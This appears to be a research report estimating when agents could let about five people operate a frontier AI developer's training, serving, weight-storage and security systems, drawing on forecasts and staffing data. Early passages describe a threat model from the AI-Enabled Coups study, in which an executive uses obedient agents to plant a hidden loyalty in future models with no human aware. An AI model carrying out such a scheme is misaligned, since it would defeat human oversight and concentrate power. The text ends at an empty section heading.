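# When could a handful of people run a frontier AI developer's whole technical stack?

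## What a frontier AI developer's technical stack is and who runs it

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its technical stack is the set of systems it needs to train models, serve them to users, store their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and manage security for all three. Thousands of people work at these companies. Agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work with software tools, now do a growing share of the technical work. At some point they might do enough of it for a handful of people (about five or fewer) to keep the whole stack running.

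The number matters because people whose work a company needs have some hold over it, since they can refuse an order, leak it or leave. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research group Forethought of how a few people might seize power with AI, starts from the observation that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI staff loyal to a single person would end that reliance. An AI company's chief executive who had replaced employees with obedient agents could order the agents to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and no other human would know.

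It is less clear how strong that hold is today. Brookings' *Researchers united* argues that technical talent is scarce and in enormous demand, which gives staff at AI companies unusual influence over their employers. Obsolete's *AI Worker Power Is Near Its Peak* describes a more discouraging record. Google did not renew Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, in 2019 after widespread opposition among its employees, but Palantir then took the work. In 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government. Later open letters, one with nearly 1,000 signatures from Google staff, did not stop the deals they opposed. Employees who sign a letter still do the work. Refusing to do it puts more pressure on the company, but only if nobody else, human or agent, can step in. This report therefore counts operators, meaning humans whose work or approval the stack needs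 to keep running. Most employees of an AI company are not operators.

### The four functions

A training run is one long computation spread over thousands of processors that have to stay synchronized. On an ordinary day, engineers watch the model's prediction error and the speed of the run, adjust the mix of data and merge faster code. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) describes a typical run in five stages, each with its own data and settings. Staff caused about 17% of the recorded interruptions deliberately, by stopping a job to change code or data. The rest were incidents, meaning faults or alerts that someone or something must resolve. Processes crashed, disks filled up, network links failed, and some jobs hung with no error message. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists job titles that suggest who deals with these incidents, including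 an "uptime and stability lead", a "throughput lead" and a "hardware correctness lead".

One case from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, shows how such work divides between software and people. A training job hung while evaluating the model. ByteDance's fault-handling software compared what every process in the job was doing at that moment and found that one chain of six machines, which pass results to one another, had stopped at a different point from the rest. The software removed all six without trying to identify which were faulty, blocked them from further use, woke standby machines that had already passed their checks, and restarted the job. Background tests over several days then showed that two of the six had defective processor cores.

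Here ordinary automation resolved the incident for the training run without an AI agent. The diagnosis took days, but it was not urgent. An agent could plausibly do much of that testing too, though replacing the faulty parts is a job for data centre workers. If the agent could not decide whether the machines were fit to return to service and asked an engineer, that would be an escalation, meaning an incident or decision that an agent hands to a human. A stack can have many incidents and need few operators, as long as few incidents become escalations and those few can wait. But some incidents cannot wait. Wan and colleagues also describe a hang that took staff more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, and a processor that silently produced wrong results, which they found only after more than eight hours of stress testing.

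Serving means running a trained model to answer requests from users, staff or other software. Engineers release new versions, move traffic between groups of machines, add capacity and watch error rates. They usually measure the service by its availability, the share of time it works as promised. Most of these engineers specialize in reliability or in inference, the computation by which a model produces an answer. Some of them must be on call at all times.

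Many serving failures begin with a change to the system. OpenAI (2026) traced about 40 minutes of errors in ChatGPT on 14 July to a new routing configuration, which sent too much traffic to a small part of the available capacity until engineers reversed it. Eleven days later, just before two in the morning in California, a configuration update broke an internal service that handles logins. According to OpenAI (2026), engineers undid the update within an hour, but a bug in the deployment system let an automated process reinstall it, and they had to undo it again and properly block it.

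OpenAI (2026) attributed a failure on 23 July to network maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider, whose automatic defences against traffic floods then caused a second wave of problems. Full recovery took nearly seven hours. A count of OpenAI's own operators would leave out the provider's staff, even though the service depended on them.

Storing the weights routinely involves saving new ones to protected storage, sending copies to the machines that serve the model, and deciding which people and programs may read them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, which is why RAND, an American research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI company in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). During a training run, the system also saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model that often take up terabytes. If storage fails, the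 run may hang or lose progress. ByteDance guards against this by keeping copies of its checkpoints in the memory and on the disks of several machines.

The more serious risk is theft of the weights. In a newsletter about its 2024 study, RAND advised companies to reduce the number of people with access to weights and to set up programmes against insider threats. Good security practice therefore already favours giving this work to few people, regardless of what agents can do. Storage and security engineers share the work, which may not have its own team.

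Security administration covers the accounts, permissions and defences around the rest of the stack. Administrators open and close accounts, grant access, install security fixes and look into alerts about odd behaviour. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarises RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to attack a company's weights, including unpatched software flaws and stolen or misused credentials. Security engineers, system administrators and their on-call support staff do this work.

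Unlike the others, this function determines who can act. An administrator can lock a colleague out of the training cluster or let one in. A company can also adopt a quorum rule, under which an action needs approval from a set number of people out of a larger group. If the rule requires three approvals, the company would still need three people for that action even if agents did all the other work.

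### How many people the work took

OpenAI's GPT-4 report, from March 2023, credits people by team in unusual detail. Agents could not yet take over this kind of work, so the report records what people did largely by themselves. The table groups the relevant teams by function and removes duplicate names. It leaves out the vision part of the model, which had its own training teams.

| Function | Teams in OpenAI's credits | Different people |
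|---|---|---|
| Training | Training run "babysitting" 24; distributed training infrastructure 14; compute cluster scaling 10; hardware correctness 8 | 33 |
| Serving | Reliability engineering 12; inference infrastructure 10 | 21 |
| Weight storage | No team listed | – |
| Security administration | Security and privacy engineering 10; system administration and on-call support 3 | 13 |

One engineer appears under both training and serving, which makes 66 people in all. All 14 people on the training infrastructure team and all eight on the hardware team were also among the 24 who babysat the run. Names repeat across the whole document too. Learning-AI's *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4* (2023), a personal analysis of the credits, found 815 entries but only 284 different names.

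The sixty-six people each contributed at some point, and many probably took turns, so the figure doesn't measure how many OpenAI needed on any given night. We also can't infer much from a credit about whether the project would have stopped without that contribution. The figure leaves out staff at Microsoft Azure, the cloud business on whose machines OpenAI trained the model. OpenAI thanked Azure for designing and managing infrastructure but named none of its staff. It thanked Azure in the same terms in its credits for o1, a later model, but grouped its own contributors there by research and safety work, so the two models' contributors can't be compared by function.

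Newer lists from smaller organisations have much lower numbers. *K2-Horizon* (Babu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) names 13 people for pretraining and its infrastructure and 12 for inference and integration, with one person in both groups. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (Baek, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Korean model, lists 18 people in model engineering, 20 in data engineering and two in computing infrastructure. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Lübbering, Rutmann and colleagues, 2026) has the smallest crew, and credits the same four people with executing the training run, analysing its stability, debugging it in emergencies and tuning the computing cluster.

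So a handful of people can already handle a fairly large training run. This is weaker evidence about frontier developers than it seems, because the four didn't have to keep a service like ChatGPT running around the clock, and far fewer people have reason to steal weights that a developer plans to release publicly.

*DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists about 270 people in research and engineering at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, without splitting them by function. Ten of them had left the team by the time the report appeared. DeepSeek still released the model, which suggests that one person's leaving is a weak check on a developer when many others can do similar work.

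### Four questions that forecasts run together

Two forecasts of how many people an AI company needs can differ by a factor of a hundred and both be right if they answer different questions.

The number of people needed depends heavily on whether they must keep existing models running or build better ones. The 66 people in the table are under a quarter of the names in the GPT-4 credits. Most of the others worked on areas such as data, evaluation and model design, which an existing model needs much less. Building a better model also requires knowledge that is hard to write down. Xu and colleagues report two techniques that kept DeepSeek-V4's training stable, but admit that the principles behind them "remain insufficiently understood". This gap matters to people training a successor, but not to people who only serve the model. In discussing secrecy, RAND (2026) similarly notes that a company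 can gather its weights on a few secured servers, while its research insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

How long the crew must run the stack also matters. A crew that has to last a week can stop changing things, which would avoid failures like those at OpenAI on 14 and 25 July, both of which began with a new configuration. It can also leave suspect machines switched off and diagnose them later. This stops working over years, because standby machines run out, attackers find new flaws, demand grows, and postponed repairs eventually have to be made.

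The number of people a company employs can also differ from the number it needs. *The main impact from automated AI production* argues that a company might let its engineers go without intending to seize power, since people cost far more than AI and may slow the work down. It adds that a company might keep them anyway out of loyalty, worry about losing human oversight, or caution. Payroll figures therefore show how many people a company chooses to employ, not how few it could run on. A company with 5,000 employees might be able to manage with 500, and nobody outside, or perhaps inside, would know until it tried.

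Finally, whether a small crew can run the stack depends on whether their colleagues cooperate. Five people who could run it after a friendly handover might fail within a day if their colleagues resisted. People who agree to hand over their work will pass on access, write down what they know and answer questions afterwards. Those who object can close accounts, withhold approvals and raise the alarm, and they know the systems better than almost anyone. Forethought wants developers to have information security that holds even against senior executives, which would make a hostile takeover even harder.

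The main estimates of staff numbers combine these answers in different ways:

| Estimate | What has to continue | For how long | Could or chooses | Colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handful is enough by about 2028 | Building better models | Years | Could | Consent |
| Many people stay necessary for much longer | Running and building, physical upkeep included | Years | Mostly could | Consent |
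| Insiders could act earlier | Running existing models | Days to months | Could | Resist, or do not know |
| Companies' present staffing | Running and building | Open-ended | Chooses | Consent |
| Worked estimate of staff numbers and dates | All four functions, with training by known methods | A year or more | Could | Consent |

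## The case that a handful of people could run it by about 2028

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, comes closest to this view. It forecasts when AI could replace whole professions inside an AI company, rather than how many people would be needed to operate the stack. Software engineers come first, then researchers, and finally everyone who works at a computer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that could replace the researchers in 2027, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

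A handful of people could then run the stack, because almost everything staff do to it, from restarting a training run to closing an account, is done at a computer. An AI that matches top experts at any such job could also be on call at night, and the company could run many copies of it. Five people could set the goals and approve the actions that still needed human approval.

### Two milestones about staff

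*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher is a similar milestone for research, at which a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

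The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation that anyone can run with their own inputs, uses stricter definitions. An Automated Coder, working alone in a present-day company with 5% of its computing power, gets as much done as all the human coders would without AI. A Superhuman AI Researcher must pass the same test and also, with 1% of the computing power, match the research taste of a staff made up entirely of researchers as good as the company's best. The group defines research taste as skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

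Both milestones are nearly headcount forecasts, since each marks the point at which a company could do without a group of employees. But they compare AI alone with humans alone, so a company past the first milestone may still keep all its engineers because they and the agents get more done together. If it did dismiss them, it would write software about as fast as a company with no AI. That would be a terrible choice in a race against competitors, but it would probably be fast enough to keep a stack running, since OpenAI built and ran GPT-4 with little help from agents. Keeping a stack running doesn't require the second milestone, which concerns the research that goes into better models.

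### How the model arrives at a date

The model tracks progress with one quantity, effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If researchers find a method that reaches the same ability with half the computing power, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The group now usually converts effective compute to the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each tenfold rise in effective compute adds the same number of points. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the level at 161 points, growing by 15 points a year.

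To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the forecasters need to know how fast effective compute will grow and how much is needed to build it. They have three ways to estimate the amount needed.

Their original method uses time horizons, the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, as measured by the AI evaluator METR. The forecasters extend the trend and guess how long a horizon agents would need to replace a coding staff. That guess is hard to defend. In April Kokotajlo cut his from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because a new model had impressed him, and the group isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough. The forecast depends just as much on the shape of the trend. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's settings gave an Automated Coder in 2029 if each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, and in 2034 if not.

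The method they now trust most uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, subtract one from the uplift to get the extra speed, and assume that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals of *d* months:

uplift after *t* months = 1 + (uplift now − 1) × 2^(*t*/*d*)

In August, Kokotajlo's median guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

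The formula's answer shifts by more than two and a half years depending on the starting value for today's uplift, which is uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible uplift today, and starting there moves the date to spring 2030. Starting from 4, the average that Anthropic's staff reported in April, moves it to September 2027.

The doubling time also relies on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. These two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first is a median among some of the heaviest users of the company's coding agent and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. The forecasters suspect that staff overestimate their uplift, but argue that the growth rate would still be about right unless the overestimate had grown a lot.

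The third threshold is based on revenue. The leading developer's annualized revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 ECI points, so the forecasters extend that relation and guess what a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. The method ignores profit margins and how much computing power the company devotes to serving customers, both of which also affect revenue.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. Kokotajlo says he guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head. But the agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own numbers for it.

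Automation then feeds back into AI progress. As agents take over coding, a company can turn ideas into experiments faster, though the gain is limited because experiments also need computing power. How much the company learns from each experiment depends on research taste, which also improves as effective compute grows. The results make the software more efficient, although each further gain takes more research than the last. The company then has to train a new model to benefit. The group added this delay in August, and it makes very fast progress less likely. The new model is better at coding and has better research taste, and the cycle starts again.

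Once coding is fully automated, more coding helps less and less, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on research taste. In the median case of the December 2025 version, taste alone wasn't enough to sustain the acceleration, since each doubling of the speed-up took 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the simulations, successive doublings took less time.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

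The group revised its forecasts three times in 2026. These are the median dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2027 |

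The last row follows from the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, because that milestone includes the earlier one. Halstead made his first forecast in August.

In April the main reason was that agents had improved at coding faster than expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues switched to a newer version of METR's measurements and added three new models. They also shortened their estimates of the time horizon's doubling time from five and a half months to four for Kokotajlo and four and a half for Lifland. The rest of the change came from Kokotajlo's lower threshold for replacing coders.

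The August changes came mostly from the new methods, and the three forecasters adjusted the results in different directions. Kokotajlo moved his date a month earlier. Lifland moved his later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and cut its probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. The forecasts also have very long tails. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an Automated Coder would come before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

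In August the group also agreed on what it was forecasting. Until then, only some members had allowed for a slowdown, such as government intervention. From then on, every date assumed that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and the November forecast likewise assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasters hope this assumption proves false. Lifland and colleagues think a company could hand over its research by the forecast date but shouldn't, and they call for an industry-wide pause because they think companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher safe.

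The November revision was the largest, and a single document prompted most of it. METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the extra speed. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put only a 50% chance on a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

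Lifland and colleagues then estimated its arrival in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in AI's speed-up of software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
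| Speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The last two methods depend least on METR's estimate, and they give the latest dates. Those dates may be too late because neither method allows for further automation speeding up the work, though errors in staff reports may make them too early. The first method is the most sensitive to its assumptions. Its date moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, to match an earlier estimate.

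METR's guess about AI's share matters a great deal here, and outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, relays the forecasters' caution that a public curve supports the figure of 1.9, but much less public evidence supports the 80% or the 1.7 that follows from it. The same report says METR's estimate of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumptions. Near the bottom of that range, there would be little acceleration to explain.

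### How earlier predictions have done

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which AI takes over coding and then research during 2027. The group, which is unusually willing to grade its own forecasts, later added a note that 2027 had been the single year they considered most likely and that their medians were somewhat later.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They raised this to 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

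This average covers very different measures. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the best model scored 74.5% in mid-2025, against a prediction of 85%. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace the group meant to predict, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve it published, which contained an error. AI's speed-up of software research, probably the measure most relevant to staffing, was also behind the prediction, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up.

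The forecasts have also changed direction. When the group rebuilt its model in December 2025, it delayed its dates for full coding automation by three to five years. About two of those years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. In November 2026, evidence about that same speedup moved the dates earlier. Lifland and colleagues looked into why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

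This is a reasonable record for such a difficult subject, and most forecasters did worse because they expected slower progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had all underestimated progress. But forecasts that can move by years within a few months aren't precise enough to distinguish 2027 from 2029.

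### OpenAI's target and other forecasters

OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, which reports that the company announced the intern, its first step, in September. The plan is more modest than the name, which suggests something close to the Superhuman AI Researcher. Chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the plan in June. According to a Chinese report on it, 凤凰网's *奥特曼押注2028* (2026), OpenAI believes that by March 2028 AI may do a significant part of its research together with its own researchers, so the company could meet its target and still need hundreds of researchers.

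Company leaders have an incentive to overpromise. In Todd's scoring, they were the main group that had been too optimistic, though only slightly. Events they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. If the same ratio held for OpenAI's target, which was 21 months away in June, the company would reach it between March 2028 and autumn 2031.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. That forecast fits "about 2028" better than the AI Futures Project's own date does. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

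In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought distinguishes two conclusions that people draw from METR's findings. The first is that AI will soon automate AI research completely, and the second is that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He updates strongly towards the first but only moderately towards the second.

Davidson reasons through the feedback loop, in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, since about two years' worth of ordinary progress in capability seems to have added a great deal of labour. He is less sure about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments may limit how much the extra labour adds. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in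 speed while its training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster, but it doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. He thinks the third link is slightly stronger than he had believed, since some of the recent acceleration came from progress being easier than people had thought.

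Lifland and colleagues use a simple model of Davidson's as one more argument for 2027, but Davidson is less bullish than they are. His doubts mostly concern what happens after AI has automated research. This matters for a developer that wants to run on five people, because much of the work it would have to hand over to AI isn't research. Agents might learn that other work within months if progress keeps accelerating, and would take longer if it doesn't, though not necessarily long. In a version posted six days earlier, Davidson estimated that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without an accelerating loop. Agents would then need a year to 18 months to master work that would otherwise have taken them three years.

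### From coding and research to the whole stack

Neither milestone covers operations, which takes more than writing correct code. When a bad update broke OpenAI's logins in July, engineers had to notice the failure, undo the update, find out why it had come back and block it, at two in the morning, with users waiting. An AI could pass every test for an Automated Coder and still be poor at this work.

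People who hold this view have some good reasons to expect operations to follow soon. Operations work calls for many of the same skills, such as reading logs, tracing faults through code and changing settings. Running experiments also involves some operations work, and researchers at Anthropic told METR that AI helps monitor their running experiments, 凤凰网 reports. This is evidence about real work inside a frontier developer, but a mistake that ruins an experiment does much less harm than one that ruins a main training run or takes down the public service.

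An estimate from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, also helps their case. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts agents' time horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies at a half to a third of their time horizon on METR's tests, and the gap doesn't seem to be growing quickly. If time horizons double every four months, agents would reach their current METR time horizon on these company tasks in four to six months. But the estimate covers the typical task, and an operator also has to deal with rare ones.

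For everything else, people who hold this view rely on a third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the AI Futures Project's stricter version, such an AI could automate 95% of American jobs that can be done remotely, given three months of preparation and a large technology company's resources. Those jobs would probably include most reliability engineering and security administration. A developer might not have to wait for this milestone, since its agents need to master only its own few hundred jobs, not accounting or translation.

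The group has much less evidence for its forecast of this milestone than for the other two. It calls its step from research ability to general ability "very rough". The forecasters also correct the model's results by judgement. Halstead, for example, made two sensible corrections that were not based on data. He capped the time from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI at two, five or ten years in many of his simulations, to allow for automation of chip production. He then set a minimum of six months in a quarter of them, to allow for unforeseen delays.

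Tadepalli (2026) challenges this step in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. He writes that people who expect slow progress often accept that AI will automate AI research, but argue that other fields will hold AI back, for instance because the data are hard to collect. He is right that METR's findings, which concern research at one company, are not evidence for either side of that dispute. Still, operations may be one of the easier fields to enter. A developer owns the records of its past incidents, and it can cause failures on spare machines to give its agents practice. Whether it would then trust them with the real service is harder to predict.

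Quorum rules for approvals are a different problem, because they require the same number of people however capable a company's agents are. The model leaves such rules out. But a company can change its rules, and a rule that any two out of five people must approve an action would still let a handful of people run the stack. It is unclear whether managers would want so few approvers. Halstead suggests that agents' honesty and judgement may hold back coding automation if they improve more slowly than technical skill. This would also give a company reason to keep more people checking its agents' work, however good the agents were at running a cluster.

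Physical work is the weakest part of the case. All three milestones concern work at a computer, so reaching them would not let an agent replace a failed processor or repair a cooling pump. Lifland shortened his forecasts of later progress because AI might also automate hardware production and much of the economy, but that adjustment rests on judgement too. A developer could still cut its own staff to a handful by leaving physical work to a cloud provider, but over several years the stack would depend on the provider's technicians as much as on anyone at the developer.

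## The case that running it will need many people for much longer

People who expect the stack to need hundreds or thousands of operators for a long time can still accept much of the AI Futures Project's forecast, including that agents will soon write nearly all of a developer's software and do much of its research. Their argument is about the remaining work, such as replacing failed parts, dealing with suppliers and handling faults that no one has seen before. If agents can't do that work, the stack will need enough people to do it, however good the agents are at everything else.

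### The last few per cent

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the limit on how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If 95% of the work goes a thousand times as fast, the whole process goes slightly less than 20 times as fast. Making that 95% instantaneous would only raise the speedup to 20 times, because the other 5% would still take as long as before.

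The version for staff is simpler. If agents take over a share *a* of the human work, and the total amount of work stays the same, then

people still needed = people needed before × (1 − *a*)

The table applies this to three starting sizes. The first is the 66 people whom OpenAI credited with training, serving and security for GPT-4, and the other two are round numbers for illustration.

| People needed before | Agents do 90% | Agents do 95% | Agents do 99% | Agents do 99.9% |
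|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | 7 | 3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
| 500 | 50 | 25 | 5 | Under 1 |
| 5,000 | 500 | 250 | 50 | 5 |

At 95%, the smallest crew is down to a handful while the largest still has 250 people, so people disagree about dates partly because they disagree about whom to count.

In practice, the number of people needed could be higher. If the work grows tenfold while agents do 95% of it, the developer still needs half its original staff. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four people can cover at 40 hours each, even before holidays and illness. And if the remaining work falls into eight specialities, the developer may need eight experts even though there's only enough work for three.

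But Amdahl's law gives the staff needed at a given level of automation, not how long agents will stay at that level. The last 5% of the work may be the hardest to automate, in which case agents could stay at 95% for years, though a developer would also concentrate its efforts on that remaining work.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law* (2025), the software entrepreneur Steve Newman used the law to criticize the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario. In the forecast behind that scenario, AI research goes 25 times as fast once a superhuman AI researcher exists, and 2,000 times as fast with superintelligence. Newman objected that research can speed up that much only if nearly every detail of the work speeds up. AI companies also have to collect and clean data, design evaluations and manage training runs, and some of these activities will be harder to automate than others.

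In the discussion below the post, Newman gave a numerical example. Suppose the work consists of 200 activities, and AI becomes vastly better than people at 150 of them, moderately better at 40 and not much better at the last ten. If those ten make up at least 1% of the workload, research can go at most 100 times as fast.

Newman soon accepted that the objection rested mainly on a misreading of the milestones. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had pointed out that a superhuman AI researcher would probably have to match the best experts at basically everything, so no weak area would hold it back. But a milestone that broad should take longer to reach. Greenblatt made an exception for vision and physical tasks, and the physical tasks matter a great deal when counting data centre staff.

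Another reason to be careful about applying this argument to staffing is that the amount research speeds up doesn't determine how many people it needs. An agent only as good as a person at Newman's last ten activities wouldn't speed them up much, but it would do them in the person's place. Research would still be limited to a speedup of 100 times, even though it employed nobody. Conversely, a task that takes two minutes a month adds almost nothing to the workload, but the stack still needs a person if only a human can do it.

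Newman also suggested that the forecast is too optimistic if AI speeds up some tasks enormously but the range of those tasks stays narrow, or if people have to supervise as much as before. The amount of supervision is the better guide to staffing, because each engineer can get far more done while the company still needs all of them.

### Work that research benchmarks leave out

On the Latent Space podcast in February 2026, METR researcher Joel Becker gave some examples of the leftover work. When the hosts brought up benchmarks that test whether AI can reproduce research papers, he replied that even a perfect measure of AI's ability to produce new papers would cover only part of the process. He said that processors fail constantly and someone has to go to the data centre to fix them, and that someone has to call the water company when the cooling breaks down. He knew of no benchmark that tracked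 such work, and he thought 90% automation wouldn't be enough for AI to improve itself without people.

He also doubted that anyone could list all the necessary capabilities in advance. He expected that if researchers picked the ten that matter most, an eleventh would turn up that seemed obvious afterwards. This is the hardest part of the case to answer, because researchers can't show that agents are ready for a task no one has thought of.

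METR's own tasks have a related gap. Becker described them as neatly contained, with little contact with the outside world, and METR wants a skilled person with no background knowledge to be able to do them. That excludes much real work, which depends on detailed knowledge of a particular situation. In OpenAI's login failure in July, for example, general coding skill was less useful than knowing how the deployment system behaved. Incident-response benchmarks now cover some of this work, but only the part done in software.

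Some of Becker's examples are stronger than others. An agent could probably call the water company, if the company would deal with it. Some sites will also rarely need to call. According to Oracle (2025), a campus planned for OpenAI in New Mexico will cool its machines with a closed loop that needs filling only once. A person still has to fix a leaking pipe or replace a dead processor, but an agent can send that person the work order.

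The lack of a benchmark doesn't show that agents are bad at the work, either. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, by Hall, Hooker and colleagues including Newman, points out that benchmarks can understate as well as overstate what AI can do in practice. Becker expected full automation only "somewhat later" than research benchmarks would suggest, without giving a date. He said he had believed that time horizons double every seven months, but that a recent model was evidence against this.

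### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, make a different argument, about how organisations change. They first set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is in the same class as electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything, but slowly, because people first had to build products around them and then reorganise their work.

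In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026, latest version November), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of social transformation more than the technology will. Their example is that AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They treat such a bottleneck as something to study and perhaps loosen, so they aren't predicting that it will last forever.

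The argument would apply to an AI developer roughly as follows. Agents become good enough to administer security, but the company has written its approval procedures for people, and its large customers want a named engineer to answer for failures. Managers keep the engineers while they let the agents handle small incidents, and extend the agents' permissions only after months without a disaster.

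The group also doubts that agents are as capable as the benchmarks suggest. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power to work on the central questions of unpublished research papers. Expert reviewers rejected the results, and Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well agents do on tasks with an easily checked answer and on open-ended ones. But the agents did all the engineering without human help, which is the more relevant result for a crew that only has to keep existing models running.

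AI developers are also a hard case for a theory of slow adoption, because they adopt AI faster than almost anyone. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) acknowledged that their field was the first to face the question of how to adapt. He also said that his framework holds unless and until there is some discontinuity, such as AI improving itself, which is what the AI Futures Project forecasts. Even then, he doesn't expect any milestone in a laboratory to put everyone suddenly out of work, but we can infer little from that about a few hundred engineers at one company.

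Most of the delays in this argument come from a developer's choices, and a small group that had seized control could skip the procedures that cause them. But adoption also affects whether a small group could run the stack. A developer that has never let agents run its cluster unsupervised hasn't found out which permissions the agents lack or which instructions its engineers never wrote down. Five people who took over such a company would have to discover these gaps during their first emergency.

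### People on other payrolls

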